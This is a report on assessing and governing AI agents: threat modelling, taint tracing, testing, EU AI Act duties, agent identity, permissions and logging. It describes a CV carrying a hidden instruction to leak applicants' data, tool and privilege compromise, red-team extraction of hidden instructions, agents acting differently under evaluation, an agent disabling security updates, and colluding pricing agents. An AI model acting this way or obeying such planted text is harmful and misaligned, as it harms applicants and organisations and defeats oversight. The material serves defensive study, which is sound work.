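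Reversing an action may also fail to undo the harm. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, Dayos can restore the account but cannot retrieve anything the impostor has copied. Requiring the user to confirm the reset doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. The case is a useful model of how to structure an assessment, but IMDA reports the savings without any error rates, so it is weak evidence that Dayos put the boundaries in the right places.

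### Limiting what the agent can do

Setting an agent's limits comes before testing because the limits change what needs to be tested. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task needs, writing a fixed procedure for tasks that follow a process, and preparing a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software to instructions in a prompt. For example, access controls can stop an agent from using a payment tool even if it ignores an instruction not to use it. Where software cannot enforce a limit, IMDA advises organisations to add monitoring or human review.

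Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the banking group OCBC, uses tightly limited agents to draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth. The agents read tax submissions, property documents and similar papers. Each has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Human reviewers check the material at critical points and give final approval. Two of IMDA's factors raise the risk here, because the data is sensitive and the domain has little tolerance for error. The bank compensates for this by giving the agents little autonomy and no power to decide.

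### Threat modelling and taint tracing

A risk estimate based on ordinary errors will be too low if someone is trying to cause errors. Threat modelling addresses this by working out the specific sequences of actions an attacker could use to compromise the system. IMDA names memory poisoning (planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory), tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats to agents.

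The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. An assessor who rated each component separately would have passed the tool as harmless and missed the access it gave to the agent's privileges.

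Taint tracing is a way of finding such routes. It maps a system's workflows and follows untrusted data through them. For a group of recruitment agents, an assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Mark every input that outsiders control, such as CVs and applicants' emails.
2. Follow each input through the agents, their memory and their tools, and mark everything it influences.
3. Find the points where marked data could affect a sensitive action, such as sending an email.
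4. Block the route there, or add a check.

Suppose a CV contains a hidden instruction to send other applicants' details to an outside address. One agent summarises the CV, another ranks the summaries and a third writes to candidates. The third agent never opens the CV, but the instruction may reach it through the summary. Denying that agent access to other applicants' records would prevent this leak.

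*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a paper on risk assessment at Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, considers threat modelling highly complex for developers without cyber security training. A threat model also covers only the routes to harm that the assessor knows about, and an agent that can open any web page or find new tools will create routes the assessor did not include.

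Threat modelling is weaker at identifying harm that doesn't involve an attacker. The six agencies give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and does so by disabling security updates to avoid restarts.

### What tests can establish

IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether the agent completes the whole task accurately, follows its procedures and seeks approval when it should, calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs and permissions, and handles errors and unusual cases. The test environment should resemble the real one, but testers must weigh realism against the risk of giving an unproven agent tools that affect the outside world.

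Risk assessments can test for specific failures. For example, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether staff at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, could use an agentic system to extract information they weren't authorised to see. The testers logged in to restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several turns, for instance by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them.

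Testers also need to examine the steps behind a result. In the trial of computer-use agents by Google and Singapore's government, one agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. Testers checked whether it left out personal details irrelevant to the application, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. Testers could have found the error from the finished form alone, but not these two causes, which call for different instructions.

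An agent that passes 300 independent runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 requests a day would fail about 100 of them. This may be tolerable for reversible actions but probably not for payments.

The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. The agencies recommend varying the agent's autonomy, its tools, the timing of the test and the presence of other agents. This makes a misleading result less likely, but no amount of testing can rule out the possibility that an agent recognises every test.

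### Starting with low-risk tasks

Given these uncertainties, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation should first limit an agent to a small set of actions, for example in a sandbox, and then widen its access and autonomy in stages. It should keep evaluating the agent to decide whether to expand access further or withdraw it after a failure. Designers should also prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

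Taken literally, the advice would rule out many of the uses that IMDA presents as responsible, including recruitment and the bank's wealth memos. The agencies seem to expect organisations to go further, because they recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. That control would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The restriction makes most sense as a starting point, and the agencies say they are cautious because current security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature.

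### Article 9 and the provider's duty

In the EU, Article 9 of the AI Act will make risk assessment a legal duty for the provider of a high-risk agent once the postponed high-risk rules apply. The provider must set up, document and maintain a risk management system and update it regularly throughout the agent's lifecycle. The process has four parts:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the agent as intended
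- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate further risks that emerge from post-market monitoring
- adopt targeted measures against the risks.

Under the Act, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so providers are not responsible for everything a customer might do.

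Foreseeable misuse may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a recruiter might reject everyone ranked below tenth without reading their CVs. Interaction with other systems matters more for agents than it did for earlier software. If applicants use their own agents to write and submit applications, the provider of a recruitment agent should expect its agent to interact with them.

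Providers must test before release, against measures and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. Probabilistic thresholds suit agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. For example, a provider might require that changing an applicant's name alters the ranking in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons. The Act supplies no figures, and the harmonised standard on risk management was still in development in October 2026, so for now providers have to choose and defend their own thresholds.

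Article 9 differs from voluntary guidance most clearly in whose losses must be considered. IMDA asks an organisation whether the residual risk is tolerable for its deployment, which could lead a company to give more weight to a lawsuit or a damaged reputation than to an applicant's lost chance of a job. Under Article 9, a provider must assess harm to the people affected and consider whether they are likely to include children or other vulnerable groups. The provider still judges what risk is acceptable, and the applicants have no part in that decision.

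### Article 27 and the deployer's duty

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use any Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses an Annex III system to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that uses a recruitment agent must therefore carry out the assessment, but a private employer that uses the same agent and provides no public services need not.

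Before first use, the deployer has to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- its arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and must update the assessment when any of the details it covers change. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and build on a data protection impact assessment it has already made.

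The two assessments complement each other because they draw on different knowledge. The provider knows how the agent works, and the council knows who applies for its jobs and whether its staff have time to review rankings. The first item is hard to complete for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the council can describe a process accurately only if it has limited what the agent may do within it.

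### Three other frameworks

An organisation might also structure this work using any of three other frameworks, from GovTech, the US standards body NIST, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator.

| | GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | MAS's AI risk guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | January 2023 | 7 October 2026 |
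| Written for | Organisations with a central governance team | Any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI | Financial institutions in Singapore |
| Treatment of agents | Entirely about agents | AI in general, adaptable through profiles | All forms of AI; consultation on agents planned for 2027 |
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 |

GovTech's framework is the most concrete. Khoo and colleagues start from an agent's capabilities, such as executing code, making business transactions or searching the internet. They assess capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. A central risk register links each risk to its source, a failure mode and the resulting harm. It also lists recommended controls at three levels, from fundamental requirements to best practice for high-risk systems.

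The developer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each of the two scores, and only risks that reach both minimums need specific controls. The paper applies this to two hypothetical agents. A research agent that searches the web and writes reports has 38 applicable risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these need 17 controls. A coding agent that builds and deploys web applications has 48 applicable risks. Of these, 25 remain, partly because its company is more cautious and sets both minimums at 3.

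This makes a long list of risks manageable, but setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can discard the wrong ones. Under the research agent's settings, a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would be discarded, while a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood would stay. If the company multiplied the scores, the discarded risk would rank higher, at 15 against 12. An organisation could correct this by requiring controls for every risk with the top impact score. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical testing of the register's risks and controls to future work.

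NIST's framework is broader and less specific. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the context and identify risks), measure (analyse and test them) and manage (prioritise them and act). Khoo and colleagues object that both the framework and the EU AI Act state clear principles without examining specific technical measures.

The framework deals with this partly through profiles, which adapt the four functions to a particular technology or sector. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. It covers risks that agents inherit from language models, including false outputs and prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that the model reads). Organisations can also write their own profiles. A profile for agents could map the risks using IMDA's ten factors and measure them by testing tool calls and approvals.

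The MAS guidelines carry more weight for the companies they address because MAS supervises those companies. Xinhua reports in *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) that institutions should strengthen oversight with clear accountability, identify and manage risks across the AI lifecycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the board and senior management should set the institution's risk appetite, which places the decision about residual risk above the team that built or bought the agent.

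Institutions should meet sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the November 2025 draft as covering oversight, risk management systems and policies, lifecycle controls, and institutions' skills and capacity. If the final version keeps that order, the lifecycle controls on individual systems fall under the 2028 date.

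These expectations also apply to agents that a bank buys, because the bank is accountable for AI in its services even when another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The guidelines already apply to agents, but Tan reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. Meanwhile, banks can use a toolkit that MAS developed with a group of financial institutions and other companies and published in March 2026. The toolkit covers agents, and its handbook gives practical advice on managing AI risks, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

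### Can an advance assessment cover several interacting agents?

All these methods work best when an assessor can list what the system might do. Interacting agents make the list much longer. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents across almost all its functions. These agents could form 325 pairs and 2,600 groups of three, without counting the different orders in which they could act.

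Agents that each work as designed can still fail when they interact. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Both could pass their own tests, yet together they could leave a customer with a promised refund that the company blocks. Pricing agents at different companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in conventional pricing algorithms and are now looking for it in agents built on language models.

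The frameworks agree that assessing each agent separately is not enough. IMDA advises organisations to test agents individually and then together, and to check how the others respond when an attacker has compromised one. Khoo and colleagues say that risks from combined capabilities may remain after controls are applied. An agent that reads confidential files and an agent that posts to the web may each be safe alone, but can leak data once they exchange messages. The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify agents together if they form one complex system, which suggests a joint assessment under Article 9 as well.

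The six agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between components. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and map which people and components control which others. They then ask when each command would be unsafe, for example because it came too late or did not come at all. For the refund agents, they would ask what happens if the block arrives after the support agent has promised the money. An organisation can do this on paper before building anything, while it can still change the design.

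These methods can describe a fixed group of agents under one organisation's control reasonably well. They are much less reliable when agents from different companies interact because, as IMDA notes, an organisation may be unable to inspect the other side's system. IMDA recommends deploying gradually and continuing to test and monitor, since some failures appear only over time and under realistic conditions. An organisation can also reduce the problem by restricting which agents its own agents may contact and what they may exchange. A recruitment agent that accepts only completed application forms from outside is easier to assess than one that negotiates freely with applicants' agents.

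## Data, documentation and agent identity before launch

An agent's log is hard to interpret without records made before the agent started. Suppose a council's log shows that "agent 14" emailed a rejection to a job applicant at 10:42. To judge whether this was a mistake, an investigator needs to know which version of the agent was running, whether it was allowed to send rejections, who had asked it to act and how it had performed in tests. If nobody wrote this down beforehand, the council may be unable to find out, because the provider may since have replaced the model, rewritten the instructions and removed the email tool.

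Once the postponed rules apply, the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk agent to prepare much of this information before release, under its duties on data, technical documentation, instructions for deployers and registration. The Act does not require a separate identity for each running agent, but the voluntary guidance from Singapore and the six cyber security agencies covers this.

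### Training, validation and test data

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train a model, tune it (validation data) and evaluate the finished system (test data). The provider must know where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what assumptions it rests on, and must check it for gaps and for biases that could harm people. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. It must also suit the setting where the system will be used, so CVs from Frankfurt banks would be poor test data for an agent that will recruit care workers in rural Spain.

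Most providers of agents did not train the underlying model and cannot inspect its training data. If a system is developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data, but it is unclear whether this limit applies to a provider that builds on a model someone else trained. The developer of a general-purpose model must at least tell such providers what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it selected the data. A provider that fine-tunes the model itself must meet all of Article 10's requirements for the data it adds.

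Test data is therefore the part of Article 10 that most providers can control, and an agent needs more of it than a simple ranking model does. The agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return and what its memory contains, so a set of CVs alone is not enough. Testing 500 CVs with five memories and eight combinations of tools would take 20,000 runs, and more if any were repeated to allow for randomness.

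The duty also does not fully cover bias that an agent acquires through its memory. If a manager rejects three applicants who have taken career breaks, and the agent notes that this manager prefers unbroken careers, it may then rank parents returning to work lower. Examining the original datasets would not reveal this bias. Article 15 of the Act partly addresses the problem by requiring providers to limit biased feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A provider could also restrict what the agent may remember about hiring decisions, and test it with memories built up over several months.

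Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The use must still be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. An employer could therefore check whether its agent ranks disabled applicants lower, a bias that may come from the employer's own instructions.

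### Technical documentation for a changing agent

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must allow authorities to assess whether the system complies, and the provider has to keep it for ten years after release. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones
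- the outside software and AI systems it can interact with
- any models and tools from other companies, and how the provider integrated them
- the system's architecture, main design choices and data
- test methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- measures for human oversight and cyber security
- changes the provider has planned in advance, and how the system will still comply after them.

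Small companies may provide these details in a simplified form.

The entry on planned changes matters most for an agent. If an agent can find new tools while it works, its list of outside software may be out of date within hours of release. A provider could instead document the limits within which the agent may change, by specifying the approved tools and versions, the permissions for each, and what the agent may store in memory and for how long. Switching between two approved calendar services would then be a planned change, while connecting the agent to applicants' social media accounts would be an unplanned one that requires the provider to reassess the risks.

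Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They consider this more important than classifying the agent's architecture, because most agents have a similar design and the laws that apply depend on what an agent does and to whom. For a recruitment agent, the connected systems might include the applicant tracking software, a calendar, email and the personnel database.

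The inventory is more useful to investigators if the provider saves a dated copy of the agent's configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, every time it changes. Each log entry can then refer to the configuration in force at the time. Otherwise, an investigator might judge a decision from March by instructions the provider wrote in June.

### Instructions for reading the logs

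Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, the human oversight it needs and any planned changes. Where relevant, they must also explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

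This last item is difficult for an agent because many log entries record responses from other companies' tools. An entry marked "success" from an email service may mean only that the service accepted the message, even if the applicant never received it. Good instructions would explain such codes, show how to link the entries for one task and identify actions that the log cannot capture. They would also need updating whenever the provider adds a tool with its own codes.

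Deployers cannot count on finding such information in public. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents in 45 fields, including developer, design, autonomy, interaction with other systems and safety evaluation. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

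The index measures disclosure, so the other developers may have done safety testing without publishing the results. Some may share them privately with customers. But a small company choosing an agent to buy often has only the public information, which for most of these products would not be enough for the risk assessment it is supposed to make.

### Registration in the EU database

Before releasing a high-risk agent for most of the uses in Annex III, the provider must register itself and the agent in an EU database under Article 49. Most entries are public and include the agent's intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and its instructions for use. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure in national registers. Providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk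 category register with a shorter form.

Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private employers need not. An applicant could therefore find out from the database that a council uses a certain recruitment agent, but not that a supermarket does.

A change to an agent's tools or memory requires an update to its database entry only if the registered information becomes inaccurate. The entry also describes a product, not an individual agent. If a council ran 40 copies of a product with different permissions, all 40 would share one entry, so the database could not help an investigator tell one copy from another.

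### A verifiable identity for each agent

Organisations already give each employee an account, which lets them control access and trace actions to a person. IMDA recommends extending this practice to agents by giving each one a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to someone accountable for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want every agent to have its own keys or certificates.

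A cryptographic identity usually relies on a pair of keys. The agent keeps one key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a council followed the six agencies' advice, a request for an applicant's file could work as follows:

1. Before launch, the council issues the agent its keys and records its public key, role and responsible department in a registry.
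2. The agent asks the applicant database for a file and signs the request with its secret key.
3. The database checks the signature and confirms that the agent is in the registry.
4. A central service decides whether the agent may see this file for this task.
5. The database records the agent's identity and the decision.

A valid signature shows that someone used the agent's key, but that person may have stolen it. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. They recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and checks that the agent is running the expected code. These checks cannot show that the agent understood its task. For example, an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a CV will still sign the resulting email correctly.

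The agencies also recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both sides of a connection prove their identities, and say it prevents anyone from later denying an agent's actions. This is an overstatement, because the protocol identifies the parties to each other during the connection but does not leave a signed record of each command for an outside investigator. Signing commands, which the agencies recommend separately, would provide better evidence.

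IMDA allows an agent's identity to be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is risky if the supervising agent is itself tied only to another agent, because the delegation chain might never reach a person. An organisation can prevent this by requiring every chain to end with a named employee or department.

The record should also show the capacity in which the agent acted. Agent 14 might send one rejection on a recruiter's instructions and another as part of an automatic nightly process. Without this detail, the two entries could look identical, but an investigator would speak to the recruiter about the first and to the department that set up the process about the second.

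### Permissions no wider than the user's

IMDA advises that, as a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a recruiter who cannot see salary records should not be able to get them through an agent. IMDA also recommends limiting permissions to a set period or session and recording every delegation.

The six agencies illustrate the risk of having no such limit with a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

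IMDA's rule does not fully solve the problem if the agent also has permissions of its own that come with its role. The employee did not grant the update agent any new authority but took advantage of what it already had. A stricter rule would allow an action only if it falls within the permissions of the agent, the user and the task:

*allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions*

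The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. Under this rule, the agent could install the patch for an authorised user but could not delete the logs, because neither the employee's permissions nor the task would include deleting them. However, the agent could no longer perform legitimate services that its user cannot perform directly, such as resetting a locked account. The organisation would have to approve each of these exceptions individually.

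In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that handles customer support tickets keeps relying on authorisation decisions cached at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for every request, which also lets an organisation withdraw access mid-task.

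The rule is harder to apply when an agent works for several people. IMDA says current authentication systems are usually designed for a single individual and work poorly when users have different permissions or when agents create other agents. If two recruiters with access to different vacancies ask for a joint report, the agent could use only the files both are allowed to see, which may be too few, or combine everything and reveal some files to the wrong recruiter. Giving each recruiter a separate report would be safer.

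The two sets of guidance differ on delegation between agents. IMDA says authorisations should generally be non-transferable. The six agencies accept delegation if it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, but say agents must not widen their own privileges. Their approach is more practical for systems with several agents, and the recorded chain would let an investigator trace an action back to the person who authorised it.

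### Registries and bills of materials

A registry is a record of the agents an organisation has. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. The six agencies would also use the registry to control access. They say operators should regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and systems should refuse any agent or key it does not list. If an employee set up an unapproved agent, it could not connect to the personnel database.

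China's Implementation Opinions propose a much larger registry. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the government plans to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would manage digital identities, help people and software find agents, and publish declarations of what each agent can do. Users could also look up an agent's developer, protocols and compliance certificates. Unlike an internal registry, this could help when agents from different companies interact. But the Opinions do not specify who would run the platforms or whether registration would be mandatory. They also treat the platforms separately from the filing requirements for sensitive sectors.

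| Register | Kept by | What it lists | Main use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | European Commission | High-risk products, and their use by public authorities | Public scrutiny and supervision | Binding law |
| Singapore's central catalogue | The organisation that deploys the agents | Each agent's identity and permissions | Tracking agents and removing old ones | Voluntary guidance |
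| Six agencies' trusted registry | The developer or operator | Each agent's identity and authorised role | Refusing access to unknown agents | Voluntary guidance |
| China's registration platforms | Not specified | Agents' identities, capabilities, developers and certificates | Finding and checking other parties' agents | Policy plan |

An organisation also needs to know which software components each agent contains. A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, with details such as their versions and suppliers. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, the organisation can search its lists to find the affected agents. The six agencies recommend consulting US guidance on these lists when buying agents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on product security, will require manufacturers to draw up such a list for the software products it covers.

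The list is less complete for an agent than for conventional software. According to the agencies, agents and tools may load new packages while running, and attackers may publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. A remote tool can also change while the agent that calls it stays the same. The agencies therefore recommend that the organisation keep a registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions, which it checks regularly. But it may have to rely on the supplier to announce a new version of an online service.

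### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST is trying to turn these ideas into common standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI will support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity.

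In January 2026, CAISI issued a request for information on securing agents, with comments due by 9 March. The law firm Pillsbury lists the request's topics as threats specific to agents, human oversight and access controls, secure development, and monitoring and incident response. Pillsbury notes that NIST's work often influences procurement and what regulators expect. A bank might therefore have to show that its agents follow a NIST standard even if no law requires it.

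NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) concentrates on identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to test how well existing standards work for agents. The standards under consideration include:

- OAuth, which issues tokens that give software limited access to a service
- OpenID Connect, which adds information about who or what is asking
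- SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes identities across several systems
- Next Generation Access Control, which sets detailed permissions and can update them after an event.

These standards could support much of what IMDA and the six agencies recommend, but much is still unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. They also ask whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. For example, a recruiter might be allowed to see an applicant's interview times and a list of medical appointments without names, but the agent could combine them and reveal that the applicant is ill.

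The project would initially cover only agents inside organisations, where operators have more control over them and the systems they use. It would exclude the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources, which China's registration platforms might help with. The narrower scope makes the project more manageable, but it would do little for an organisation whose recruitment agent receives applications from candidates' own agents.

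The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) description of a conference talk on 10 November. The demonstration project, which was still at the planning stage then, is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples that use commercially available technology.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines matter for agents because a stolen token can let an attacker act in an agent's name. NIST staff have also started a blog series on agent identity, which includes Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) from August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) from October.

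The US government faces the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said the government did not yet have a unified system for identifying agents across agencies. Without one, an agency that receives a request from another agency's agent may be able to verify the connection but not who authorised the agent or what it is allowed to do.

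## Logging what an agent does

An investigator can use a verified identity to find out which agent sent a command, but needs a log to find out what led to the command and what happened next. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, from the same postponed dates as the other high-risk duties. Voluntary guidance from Singapore, the six cyber security agencies and China already covers agents of every kind, and much of it is more specific than the law.

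### What Article 12 requires

The recording must be automatic, so a provider cannot meet the duty by having staff write up events afterwards. It must also cover the system's whole life up to decommissioning, not only the current release, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
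- supporting the provider's post-market monitoring
- helping deployers monitor how the system operates.

The Act prescribes no log format, and it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider decides what to record.

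This freedom may leave investigators with too little information. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, argues that the three purposes concern the system as a whole. A provider could log enough to serve all three and still not know which retrieval, tool call or model step decided a contested case. For example, daily counts of errors and rejections would help a provider notice that a recruitment agent had become stricter, but would not explain why it rejected one applicant. The technical documentation would not explain this either, because it describes how the components generally work together, not what they did on a particular day.

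A strict authority could respond that Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that an agent that rejects people needs a step-by-step record. The text permits that reading but does not require it. Mahale found that the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping use "traceability" only once, without defining it, and never use "agent".

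The timetable creates another gap. Since 2 August 2026, according to Mahale, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The logging duty for those systems starts 16 months later, so an applicant refused credit in early 2027 could demand an explanation from a lender whose system did not have to keep a log. The gap is limited because Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a lender can often explain without knowing which component caused the result.

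Logging also does not replace human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that oversight is a separate duty under Article 14. A log can record a harmful payment perfectly even when no one could have stopped it.

### The unfinished standards

In its 2025 request for a harmonised standard, the Commission only asks the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12 and names no log contents. Mahale calls this circular, since the law leaves the details to the standard and the request refers back to the law. The standards bodies themselves have to supply any detail that Article 12 leaves open.

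Two standards on AI system logging are in development, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and can give a presumption of conformity.

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), closed in February 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text had reached stage 50.20, the final ballot, by 28 August.

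The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from May and was open for comment until 20 August. It is organised around Article 12's purposes, with separate headings for events that indicate hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers. Other headings cover protecting logs and continually reassessing which events to record. According to the German technical association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment.

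According to its introduction, the draft contains requirements for determining exactly which events to log. This suggests that providers will get a method for choosing events, not a single list for every system. A method suits agents because their tools differ widely, but two providers could follow it and still produce logs that are hard to compare. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That judgement predates the May draft, so it may be too pessimistic about logging.

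Two standards could each cover only part of what a provider needs to record about human approval. Nannini and colleagues described the logging draft as covering human oversight too, but the standards bodies have since moved oversight to a separate part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists that part as open for comment until 7 October 2026. A provider will probably need both the logging and oversight documents to decide how to record who approved an agent's action and what that person saw.

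### Singapore's selective approach

IMDA advises organisations to decide first what they want the log for, such as intervening in real time or debugging. These aims require different records. To stop a bad payment, a system must record the attempt before the money leaves, whereas an engineer fixing a fault needs the inputs and outputs of each step.

Organisations should prioritise high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and updates to database records. IMDA also recommends monitoring several layers, including the user's exchanges with the agent, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning. If a user asked for a refund of €20 and the tool call requested €200, comparing the layers would show that the error arose inside the agent. Organisations should also ensure that nobody can delete records of failures and problematic runs.

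The Model Context Protocol is a convenient place to record tool calls. It sits between the agent and the organisation's systems, so IMDA suggests that it could log all the traffic between them.

### The six agencies' comprehensive approach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for much more. They recommend that developers build in comprehensive logging by default, and that operators monitor and record:

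- user prompts
- tool calls, their results and the information retrieved
- interactions with the agent's memory
- the agent's internal reasoning, decisions and actions
- changes to identities and privileges
- exchanges between agents, in a unified log.

The agencies also say that agents should have no write access to logs. Separate software, such as the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools, must therefore create the entries. A person should review and approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Either rule could have stopped the agent in the agencies' scenario from deleting firewall logs.

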